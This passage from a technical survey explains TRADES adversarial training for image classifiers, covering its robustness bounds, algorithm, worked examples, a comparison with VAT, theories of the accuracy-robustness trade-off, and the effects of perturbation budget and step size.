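A simplified version with one kind of input shows how it works. Every input has the label +1 with probability 0.7 and gets the same score, slightly below zero. The classifier therefore always predicts −1, and its natural error is 0.7, while the lowest possible is 0.3. Because its prediction never changes, it has no decision boundary and no boundary error, so the left-hand side is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With the logistic loss, the first term on the right is ψ⁻¹(0.119) = 0.4. The product f(x′)f(x) is a small positive number, so a λ much smaller than that product makes the penalty practically zero, and the right-hand side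 is also practically 0.4.

All the error in this example is natural error, so the lower bound mostly confirms that the 2006 result is tight. It doesn't show how closely the penalty follows boundary error when there is some, which is the new part of the theorem.

The example also shows why the upper bound needs ψ⁻¹. In the university lecture *Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang (2025) states the bound informally without it. That version is correct for the hinge and sigmoid losses, where ψ(t) = t. For the logistic loss, it fails in this example because the left-hand side is 0.4 and the right-hand side would be only 0.119.

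### The check on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues also measured both sides of the upper bound on the real task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s. They trained a small convolutional network with the hinge loss, an L∞ budget of 0.1 and 20 inner steps. An ordinary network made no errors on the clean test images and had a hinge loss of zero, so they set both minimum values to zero. The left-hand side is then the robust error. The table shows it beside the right-hand side, which is the sum of the robust error and the gap they reported.

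| λ | Robust error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57% | 1.24% |
| 3 | 0.59% | 1.18% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 0.66% | 1.25% |

The bound exceeds the robust error by between 0.59 and 0.68 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that the bound is tight. It is tight in absolute terms, but the gap is about as large as the robust error itself, so the bound is roughly twice the robust error. Almost all of the bound comes from the penalty. At λ = 2, the clean hinge loss contributes only 0.07 of the 1.24 points.

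A factor of two between the bound and the robust error matters little when the robust error is below 1%. If the same factor held for a CIFAR-10 network with a robust error above 40%, the bound would exceed 80% and be of little use as a guarantee. Both quantities are also estimates, because they were computed with 20-step PGD, which only approximates the worst case.

### From two classes to many

The upper bound suggests minimising its right-hand side. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proposed

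minimise over f: E[ φ( f(x)y ) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ]

This sum leaves out ψ⁻¹ to simplify the implementation and relies on λ to make up for its effect. It is therefore no longer an upper bound on robust error for every calibrated loss, though it still is for the hinge loss.

For more than two classes, they replaced φ with a loss 𝓛 that compares two lists of class probabilities, such as cross-entropy, and moved λ outside it. With β = 1/λ, the objective is

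minimise over θ: E[ 𝓛( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 𝓛( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

where f(x) is now the network's output after the softmax.

The effect of λ depends on whether it is inside the loss or multiplies it. In the two-class objective, λ is inside the loss. With the hinge loss, the penalty is max(1 − f(x)f(x′)/λ, 0), which reaches zero once the product of the two scores is at least λ. So λ sets how confident the network must be on both inputs to avoid a penalty. With λ = 2 and a score of 1 on both, the penalty is 0.5, even though the prediction has not changed. In the multi-class objective, β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β strengthens it at every confidence level.

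The code that Zhang, Yu and colleagues released also departs from the theory by using KL divergence instead of cross-entropy as its penalty. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain the network is about the clean image.

This entropy doesn't depend on x′, so the search for the worst perturbation gives the same result with either loss, but the weight updates differ. Cross-entropy would also penalise uncertain predictions on clean images, much as the two-class penalty does, while KL divergence is zero whenever the two predictions agree. In their VAT experiments on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with few labels, Miyato and colleagues got better results when they added the entropy of the clean prediction as an extra loss.

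TRADES differs from adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defence, mainly in the loss it uses for the penalty. Adversarial logit pairing penalised the L2 distance between the clean and perturbed logits, and it also used the true label to search for its perturbation. According to the instructions for the released TRADES code, the penalty should use a calibrated loss and not an L2 distance. The theory gives only limited support for this advice, since the theorems cover two classes and a penalty of a different form.

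Having many classes may cause a further problem. *THAT* (2021), which proposes an alternative to TRADES for large datasets, argues that the bound is no longer tight beyond two classes and that the KL penalty behaves badly when there are very many. A typical ImageNet prediction has a few sizeable probabilities and nearly a thousand tiny ones, and the penalty depends on all of them. Suppose the tiny ones add up to 10% and a perturbation halves each of them. They then contribute 0.1 × log 2 ≈ 0.07 to the KL divergence, although none of those classes was likely to become the prediction. This matters much less on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

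The theorems support the general form of the objective, a clean loss plus a penalty on the worst change within the budget. They don't guarantee that a network trained with the released code is robust, so that has to be shown by experiment.

### The algorithm

With K inner steps of size η, an update runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and labels.
2. For each image x, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel. This is the starting point x′.
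3. Compute the KL divergence between the predictions at x and x′, and its gradient with respect to x′.
4. Move every pixel of x′ by η in the direction of the gradient's sign, then project x′ back to within ε of x. Do steps 3 and 4 K times.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on the clean images plus β times the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions, and update the weights once.

The search differs from PGD only in its starting noise and its loss. The noise is needed because, as in VAT, the gradient at the clean image is zero. Its standard deviation of 0.001 is small compared with the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, but large enough to make the gradient nonzero. The gradient is still tiny, but the search uses only its sign, so its magnitude doesn't affect the step size.

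The first step is closely related to power iteration. Near the clean image, the gradient at x + n is approximately Hn, where n is the noise and H is the same matrix of second derivatives that VAT uses. VAT rescales this vector to length one and then usually moves the full distance its budget allows. TRADES takes the vector's sign, moves a short distance and computes a new gradient there, so it can follow changes in the network's output that a quadratic approximation at the clean image misses.

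For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.031, η = 0.007 and K = 10. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the ε limit in about five steps, which leaves about five for pixels that change direction. For MNIST, they used ε = 0.3, η = 0.01 and K = 40. They set β to 1 or 6 in their main experiments, and the recommended range in the code's instructions is 1 to 10.

The search is essential for robustness. Stability training, a method from 2016, compares the clean prediction with the prediction under Gaussian noise, without any search. When Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, its accuracy was 94.64% on clean images but only 0.15% under PGD-20. Random perturbations produced part of VAT's improvement in clean accuracy, but in this experiment they gave almost no protection against an attacker.

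### A worked example

This example uses the logistic classifier from the last section, with weights (3, 4), and an input with label +1 and a clean logit of 1. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.731. The L∞ budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.02.

Suppose the starting noise is (−0.0005, −0.001). The logit falls very slightly, to 0.9945, so the KL divergence grows if it falls further. Both weights are positive, so the gradient's sign is negative in both coordinates, and each step subtracts 0.02 from each. The fifth step would take the perturbation to (−0.1005, −0.101), and the projection brings it back to (−0.1, −0.1). The logit is now

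1 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.3

and the probability of the correct class is q ≈ 0.574. The KL divergence is

0.731 log(0.731/0.574) + 0.269 log(0.269/0.426) ≈ 0.053

The cross-entropy on the clean input is −log 0.731 ≈ 0.313. With β = 6, the total loss is

0.313 + 6 × 0.053 ≈ 0.63

PGD adversarial training would find the same perturbation, but its loss would be only the cross-entropy on the perturbed input, −log 0.574 ≈ 0.55. The two losses are on different scales, so a larger value does not indicate a stricter method. With β = 1, the TRADES loss would be about 0.37.

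With β = 6, replacing the KL divergence with cross-entropy would raise the total loss on this input from 0.63 to 4.1. The cross-entropy between the two predictions is about 0.64, of which about 0.58 is the entropy of the clean prediction, so most of the loss would come from the network's uncertainty about the clean input.

#### Searching without the label

PGD adversarial training uses the true label, so its search always lowers the logit in this example. The direction of the TRADES search depends on the starting noise. If the noise raises the logit slightly, the KL divergence grows in that direction, and the search ends at (0.1, 0.1), where the logit is 1.7 and the KL divergence is only 0.043. For this classifier, the TRADES search raises the logit instead of lowering it half the time, as VAT's does, and taking more steps doesn't help. In a deep network with many classes, the search can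 move in more directions, so the problem may not take this simple form.

Now suppose the classifier is wrong about the input, with a clean logit of −1 and a label of +1. The largest KL divergence within the budget is again 0.053, but it now occurs at a logit of −0.3, which is closer to the correct answer. The penalty therefore discourages the network from changing its prediction in the right direction. PGD adversarial training would instead perturb the input to lower the logit to −1.7, then train on the perturbed input with the correct label.

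### Which predictions carry gradients

During the search, only x′ changes. Torchattacks, a library of attacks, computes the clean prediction once and stores it as a constant. Code for a TRADES-style search posted on the PyTorch forum, in *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, instead recomputes the clean prediction at every step without blocking its gradient. This takes an extra forward pass each time but doesn't affect the direction of the step, because the code computes the gradient only with respect to x′.

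The weight update depends on whether the clean prediction is held fixed. VAT holds it fixed. TRADES differentiates both the clean and adversarial predictions with respect to the weights and treats only x′ as a constant, both in the last line of its algorithm and in the released code.

In the worked example, write z for the clean logit and z′ for the perturbed one. The gradients of the KL divergence are

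- with respect to z′: q − p ≈ −0.157
- with respect to z: p(1 − p)(z − z′) ≈ 0.138

With β = 6, the penalty's gradient is −0.94 with respect to the perturbed logit and 0.83 with respect to the clean logit z. Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty raises the perturbed logit and lowers the clean one until they meet. The clean cross-entropy has a gradient of p − 1 ≈ −0.27 with respect to z, so it raises the clean logit, but less strongly than the penalty lowers it.

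The clean logit may not fall, because both logits depend on the same weights. Suppose the classifier has a bias, a constant added to every logit. Its gradient is the sum of the three terms, −0.27 + 0.83 − 0.94 = −0.38, so the update raises both logits. If the clean prediction were fixed, as in VAT, the middle term would be zero and the gradient would be −1.21. Letting the clean prediction move reduces the push towards the correct class by about two thirds in this example. It also lets the network lower the penalty by becoming less confident on clean images, which is one way a large β can reduce clean accuracy.

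The gradient term p(1 − p)(z − z′) is what a squared difference between the two logits, weighted by p(1 − p), would produce. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) separates out a weighted squared-error component like this for any number of classes. The component is lost when one of the two predictions is held constant, as often happens when one network learns to imitate another. The paper changes the loss so that the component always has an effect, and also adds information about each class as a whole. Adversarial training with the new loss set a RobustBench record at the time, but that result combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

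### TRADES and VAT compared

Zhang and colleagues cited VAT as earlier work on adversarial training by regularisation and wrote that its loss lacked theoretical guarantees. Both the TRADES and VAT penalties have the form KL(p ‖ q), where p is the clean prediction and q is the perturbed one. Zhang and colleagues noted that p and q can also be swapped, which changes the divergence in the worked example only from 0.053 to 0.057.

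The norm makes a larger difference. In the same example, a VAT perturbation with an L2 budget of 0.1 lowers the logit by 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the KL divergence is about 0.026, half as large. The gap between the norms grows with the number of pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an L∞ budget of 0.031 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.7. The choice of norm is a convention, however, and either method can use the other's. The released TRADES code has an L2 option, and Andam and colleagues used a version of VAT's search for L∞ budgets.

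With the same number of inner steps K, an update takes about as much compute in TRADES as in VAT. TRADES is slower because it uses more steps. The table compares the settings in the original papers and gives the compute needed when every training image has a label.

| | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L2 | L∞ |
| Search | Power iteration, usually K = 1, then a jump to length ε | Signed gradient steps with projection, K = 10 on CIFAR-10 |
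| Starting noise | Random direction of length 10⁻⁶ | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.001 per pixel |
| Clean prediction in the weight update | Fixed | Moves |
| Usual weight on the penalty | α = 1 | β = 6, sometimes 1 |
| Backpropagations per update | K + 2, usually 3 | About K + 2, or 12 on CIFAR-10 |

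## Theory of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

The weight β in TRADES lets a designer trade some clean accuracy for robustness. This drop in accuracy may be unavoidable because accuracy and robustness conflict in the data, or better training might remove it. Researchers have proved that the conflict exists for some artificial distributions and does not exist for others. For real images, the evidence is empirical.

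### Labels that alternate

Zhang and colleagues motivated TRADES with a one-dimensional example. The input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label alternates every ε, starting with negative from 0 to ε and positive from ε to 2ε. The attacker can move x by up to ε.

The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, follows the labels exactly. But every input lies within ε of a point where the label changes, so the attacker always succeeds. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but an attack cannot increase its error because it has no decision boundary.

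| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here. If the objective to minimise is natural error plus w times boundary error, the Bayes classifier scores w and the constant classifier scores 1/2, so the constant classifier is better when w exceeds 1/2.

This proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but only for a distribution in which the attacker can change the true label. Perturbation budgets for images are supposed to be too small to change the label. If the stripes keep their width and the attacker can move x by only a tenth of that width, about a fifth of the inputs are close enough to a boundary to be pushed across it. The Bayes classifier then has a robust error of about 0.2 and is the better classifier in both accuracy and robustness.

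### Weakly predictive features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness conflict for a distribution with many features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals the label with probability p, for example 0.95. Each of the other d features has a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation 1, where μ is small.

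With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so this budget can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only that sign is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

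By the theorem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) against a budget of 2μ or more. With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the weak features of a positive input so that they look exactly like those of a negative input. The strong feature usually still indicates "positive". The same combination occurs without an attack in the 5% of negative inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with very high clean accuracy must label those inputs "negative", so it also labels the attacked input "negative". More training data can't help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

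Real images do contain fragile but useful features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, perturbed medical images so that a network misclassified each one as a randomly chosen class, then gave each image that class as its label. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new network trained on them still reached 59.24% accuracy on the original test images of PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%. (All their figures average the accuracy over classes.)

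They also trained networks with TRADES, which discourages the use of such features. On PathMNIST, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 76.08%, compared with 88.55% for ordinary training. On test images corrupted with blur, noise and other distortions, TRADES had 45.78% accuracy and ordinary training 24.89%. TRADES did better on corrupted images in four of the five datasets. The experiments show that networks rely on fragile features and lose clean accuracy without them, but don't rule out that there are equally useful robust features that current training fails to find.

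### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. The team, which included Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances, with twice the usual perturbation budget for comparison. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

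| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few bad examples, such as an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels.

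If all classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. An input from class A is at distance zero from A and more than 2ε from every other class. After a perturbation of size ε, it is at most ε from A and more than ε from the others, so the prediction stays the same.

This theorem does not contradict the earlier ones, because neither of the distributions they use meets the new theorem's condition. The alternating stripes touch, and the normal distributions of Tsipras and colleagues overlap. The dispute is therefore about which distribution real images resemble.

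The measured distances only partly support Yang and colleagues. The theorem requires classes to be well separated across the whole distribution, but the measurements cover only the collected images. Separation also doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the classes were still more than 0.062 apart, with smallest distances of 0.125 between training images and 0.098 from test to training images. A classifier that is robust on those images must therefore exist, but no training method could learn to predict random labels for new images.

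Yang and colleagues also trained networks directly on the test images, and on CIFAR-10 they reached 99.99% robust accuracy on those images. This shows that an ordinary network is flexible enough to be accurate and robust on a given set of images, but not that it can learn to be both on new ones.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) questions whether each image has one certain label. Where classes overlap, no classifier can correctly classify every example near an input. This limits certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget.

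### Smoothness and generalisation

If a robust and accurate classifier exists, something must stop current methods from finding it. Yang and colleagues considered two possible causes, that the networks are not smooth enough and that they generalise poorly from training images to new ones.

They measured smoothness with an empirical Lipschitz constant. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the perturbation that maximised the ratio of the change in the network's output to the size of the perturbation, then averaged these maximum ratios across images. A lower value means a smoother network. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.031. Each gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points. Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input.

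| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 | 14.16 | 3.94 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 | 14.80 | 44.60 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.42 | 14.23 | 47.67 |
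| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 | 14.47 | 42.65 |

TRADES with β = 6 gave the smoothest network and the highest robust accuracy. But smoothness doesn't fully explain robust accuracy, because TRADES with β = 1 had twice the robust accuracy of gradient regularisation even though their Lipschitz constants were almost the same.

The gaps between training and test accuracy are evidence of poor generalisation. With β = 6, TRADES reached about 91% robust accuracy on the training images but less than 49% on the test images. Its clean accuracy on the training images was nearly 99%, so the network was both accurate and robust on those images.

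On MNIST, the larger of two networks gained robustness without losing clean accuracy. With β = 6, it reached 99.59% clean and 98.73% robust accuracy, compared with 99.51% clean accuracy for ordinary training. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 1 to 6 reduced the Lipschitz constant from 2,145 to 201 but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.27% to 88.92%.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, this reduced the robust gap from 42.65 to 26.49 points and raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. Clean accuracy barely changed, at 84.69%, still about nine points below ordinary training. Dropout helped more on SVHN, where with β = 3 it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Better generalisation recovered part of the lost accuracy, although these figures come from single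 training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also locates the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

### Finite training data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that robust training can reduce accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists and every added example has the correct label. They studied noiseless linear regression, where the target is exactly θ*ᵀx for true weights θ*. When several weight vectors fit the training data, the method chooses the one with the smallest norm.

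Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). The minimum-norm fit is (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in its first weight. Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the minimum-norm solution sets both to 0.5. This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an error of 0.5 in the second, which was previously correct.

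The extra example's effect on new data depends on how much each input varies. Suppose the inputs are independent with mean zero, and the first two have variances 1 and 9. The expected squared error is 1 × 1² = 1 before the example is added and 1 × 0.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 2.5 afterwards, so it more than doubles even though the example is correct. Robust training adds perturbed copies of the training data, which can have the same effect.

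Their general theorem splits the change in error into a decrease from fitting the extra points and a possible increase in other directions. The increase disappears once the training data cover every direction, because only the true weights then fit the data. In this setting, the trade-off comes from having too little data.

The same group's earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), gives a more visual example where the true function is a staircase. Ordinary training on a few points produces a straight line that is roughly right everywhere. Robust training also fits the flat step around each point, and the resulting curve is far from the staircase in regions with few points.

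Experiments on real images give conflicting evidence on whether more data reduces the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this loss shrank on CIFAR-10 as the labelled training set grew, and inferred that it might vanish with infinite data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Neither result establishes what would happen with unlimited data.

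Raghunathan and colleagues also argued that if people can't see a perturbation, human vision is an example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned this argument, because machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore.

The finite-sample explanation suggests a remedy, robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra images and a second network trains robustly on them. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a version of this method removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression, given unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised both the clean and robust accuracy of TRADES, but its clean accuracy of 89.7% was still below the 95.2% from ordinary training.

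### Robust error and varying label probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attributed the trade-off to the training objective. PGD adversarial training requires the prediction at every perturbed input x′ to match the label at the original input x. If the true label probabilities change between x and x′, a perfectly accurate model fails this requirement.

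Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.6 at x and 0.8 at x′, with "dog" as the only other class. Even if a model outputs these probabilities, the KL divergence between the label distribution at x and its prediction at x′ is 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105. The TRADES penalty is also 0.105, before multiplication by β. Minimizing either divergence therefore pushes the model towards a flatter and less accurate function.

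The proposed replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's prediction at x′ with the true probabilities at x′:

SCORE = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p_true(y|x′) ‖ p_model(y|x′) ) ]

SCORE is zero for a perfectly accurate model, so under this definition of robust error, accuracy and robustness don't conflict. But SCORE can't be used directly as a training loss, because nobody knows the true probabilities at perturbed images.

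Pang and colleagues worked around this by replacing KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. Let R be the conventional robust error measured with D, and let C be the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. They proved that

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

Reducing R therefore lowers an upper bound on SCORE, but once R falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound. In a one-dimensional simulation with C ≈ 0.12, SCORE fell for about 100 training steps and began to rise once R had dropped to about C.

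They also proved that, for such a distance and β ≥ 1, the TRADES objective lies between R and (1 + 2β)R. With β = 6 the upper bound is 13R, which is loose. The result also doesn't cover the usual TRADES loss, because KL divergence violates the triangle inequality.

"Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition" replaces KL divergence, which has no upper limit, with squared error between the probabilities, which can never exceed 2. Training with unsquared distances worked poorly, but squared error improved existing methods' results under AutoAttack. With a million generated training images, the paper's models took top ranks on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in 2022.

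These results support squared error as a training loss more strongly than they support the diagnosis. If an image's true label is certain and stays the same throughout the perturbation budget, C is zero and SCORE equals the conventional robust error. The distances Yang and colleagues measured suggest that this is true of most benchmark images. Pang and colleagues expected C to be larger for more complex datasets, but they couldn't measure it on real images.

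### Excessive margins

A network's margin at an input is the distance from that input to the decision boundary. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary in certain adversarial directions. Moving the boundary too far from one class reduces clean accuracy because the network then assigns that class to some inputs from another. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), from another group, gives a similar explanation.

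Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which adds deliberately mislabelled examples to training. These train the network to change its prediction beyond a certain distance, which limits the margin. *Improving Adversarial Robustness*, a paper on a related method, describes HAT as adding a term to the TRADES loss.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli concluded that HAT improves accuracy without compromising robustness. A later comparison on CIFAR-100 is slightly less favourable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list a ResNet-18 trained with HAT at 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.39% and 24.51% for their own TRADES network. HAT gained almost four points of clean accuracy and lost less than one point of robust accuracy, though part of the difference may come from other training settings.

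### Failure cases and boundary samples

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) argues that adversarially trained networks over-learn the images they fail on, and that the decision boundary is simply too close to those images. Many newer methods assume instead that the network has not learned these images well enough. Wang and Liu measured how much perturbations changed the logits of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, random perturbations changed the logits more on images the network got wrong than on those it got right. After PGD adversarial training, a PGD-20 attack changed the logits less on images the network got wrong than on those it got right.

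The measurement could have a simpler explanation. In the logistic classifier from the last section, the strongest attack lowers the logit of any positive input by 0.7, so it succeeds only when the clean logit is below 0.7. The inputs it succeeds on are closer to the boundary, but the classifier hasn't learned them any more thoroughly than the rest. A small change in the logits is therefore weak evidence of over-learning.

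Robust perception adversarial training (RPAT) adds a term that makes the logits change evenly along the path from the clean image to the perturbed one. Halfway along, the logits should have made half their total change. The table shows RPAT's effect on a ResNet-18 trained with L∞ budgets, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy, before → after | AutoAttack accuracy, before → after |
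|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.67% → 80.02% | 47.62% → 47.47% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 55.39% → 57.50% | 24.51% → 25.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 46.75% → 48.77% | 16.60% → 16.92% |

The extra term gave TRADES about two points of clean accuracy on the harder datasets but almost nothing on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues studied "boundary samples", training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the training perturbations on these images to a tenth of the budget or to zero hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. The same reductions on all other images greatly weakened robustness.

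Their method uses weaker perturbations on boundary samples and adds a consistency penalty. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, four points and 0.3 points above TRADES. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, it reached 87.54% and 51.76%, compared with 85.35% and 51.88% for TRADES. Robust accuracy stayed almost the same in both cases, so at least two to four points of the clean accuracy lost under TRADES were avoidable.

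## Experiments on perturbation budget, step size and number of steps

The budget ε, the step size η and the number of steps K together determine how strong an attack the network faces in training.

### Step size and reach

During a search, a pixel can move at most K × η in total. Its allowed range, from −ε to +ε, is 2ε wide. The table compares these two distances for the settings of Zhang and colleagues and for later settings on CIFAR-10. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) both use the later settings.

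| Experiment | ε | η | K | K × η | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.062 |
| TRADES, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Later work, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 | 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 | 10 | 0.078 | 0.063 |

On CIFAR-10, ten steps of 0.007 cover slightly more than the full width of the allowed perturbation range, so a pixel could cross from one limit to the other. On MNIST, forty steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4 of the range's 0.6 width. This shortfall is less important because TRADES starts almost at the clean image, 0.3 from either limit. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit in 30 steps and has ten left, enough to move back by 0.1. Most MNIST pixels are also nearly black or white, so they can move far in only one direction, since pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

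If the steps are too short, part of the budget goes unused. With η = 0.001 and K = 10, a CIFAR-10 perturbation could reach only about 0.01 per pixel, a third of the budget, and raising ε would have no effect. The network would train on weaker attacks than the stated budget allows.

If the steps are too long, the search can jump over the worst perturbation. Signed steps all have the same length, so they don't shrink near a peak. Suppose the loss along one pixel rises until the change is 0.4ε and then falls. Starting from 0, steps of length ε move the change back and forth between 0 and ε, never closer than 0.4ε to the peak. Steps of ε/4 end up alternating between 0.25ε and 0.5ε, which are both within 0.15ε of the peak.

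The CIFAR-10 settings in the table use steps of about a quarter of the budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used the same ratio to attack small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. With budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step, though the attack may not have found the worst perturbation.

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks, using ten steps to search for each adversarial example. They noted that training with fewer than seven steps often causes gradient masking unless it includes special precautions. Using more than ten steps brought no significant improvement in their experiments.

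### Budgets in different norms

For a perturbation δ of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

A perturbation's L2 and L∞ lengths are equal when only one value changes, and differ most when all values change by the same amount. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an L∞ budget of 0.031 allows an L2 length of up to 1.72. For a 64 by 64 pixel Tiny ImageNet image, which has 12,288 values, the same budget allows up to 3.44.

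No L2 budget is equivalent to an L∞ budget. Gowal and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with an L2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5. This budget and an L∞ budget of 8/255 each allow perturbations that the other forbids. Under the L2 budget, an attacker who changes only one colour value can change it by sixteen times the L∞ limit. An attacker who changes every value equally can change each by only 0.009, less than a third of the L∞ limit.

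Robust accuracies under the L∞ and L2 norms aren't comparable either. Without extra data, Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% with the L∞ budget and 74.50% with the L2 budget. The two networks faced different attacks, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the L2 defence was better.

VAT's budgets for CIFAR-10 cannot be converted this way, because Miyato and colleagues whitened the images first, so ε is not in pixel units. Images vary a lot in overall brightness and little in fine texture, and whitening puts both on the same scale. A whitened perturbation of a given length therefore changes pixel values much more if it alters brightness than if it alters texture.

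### VAT's budget and power iterations

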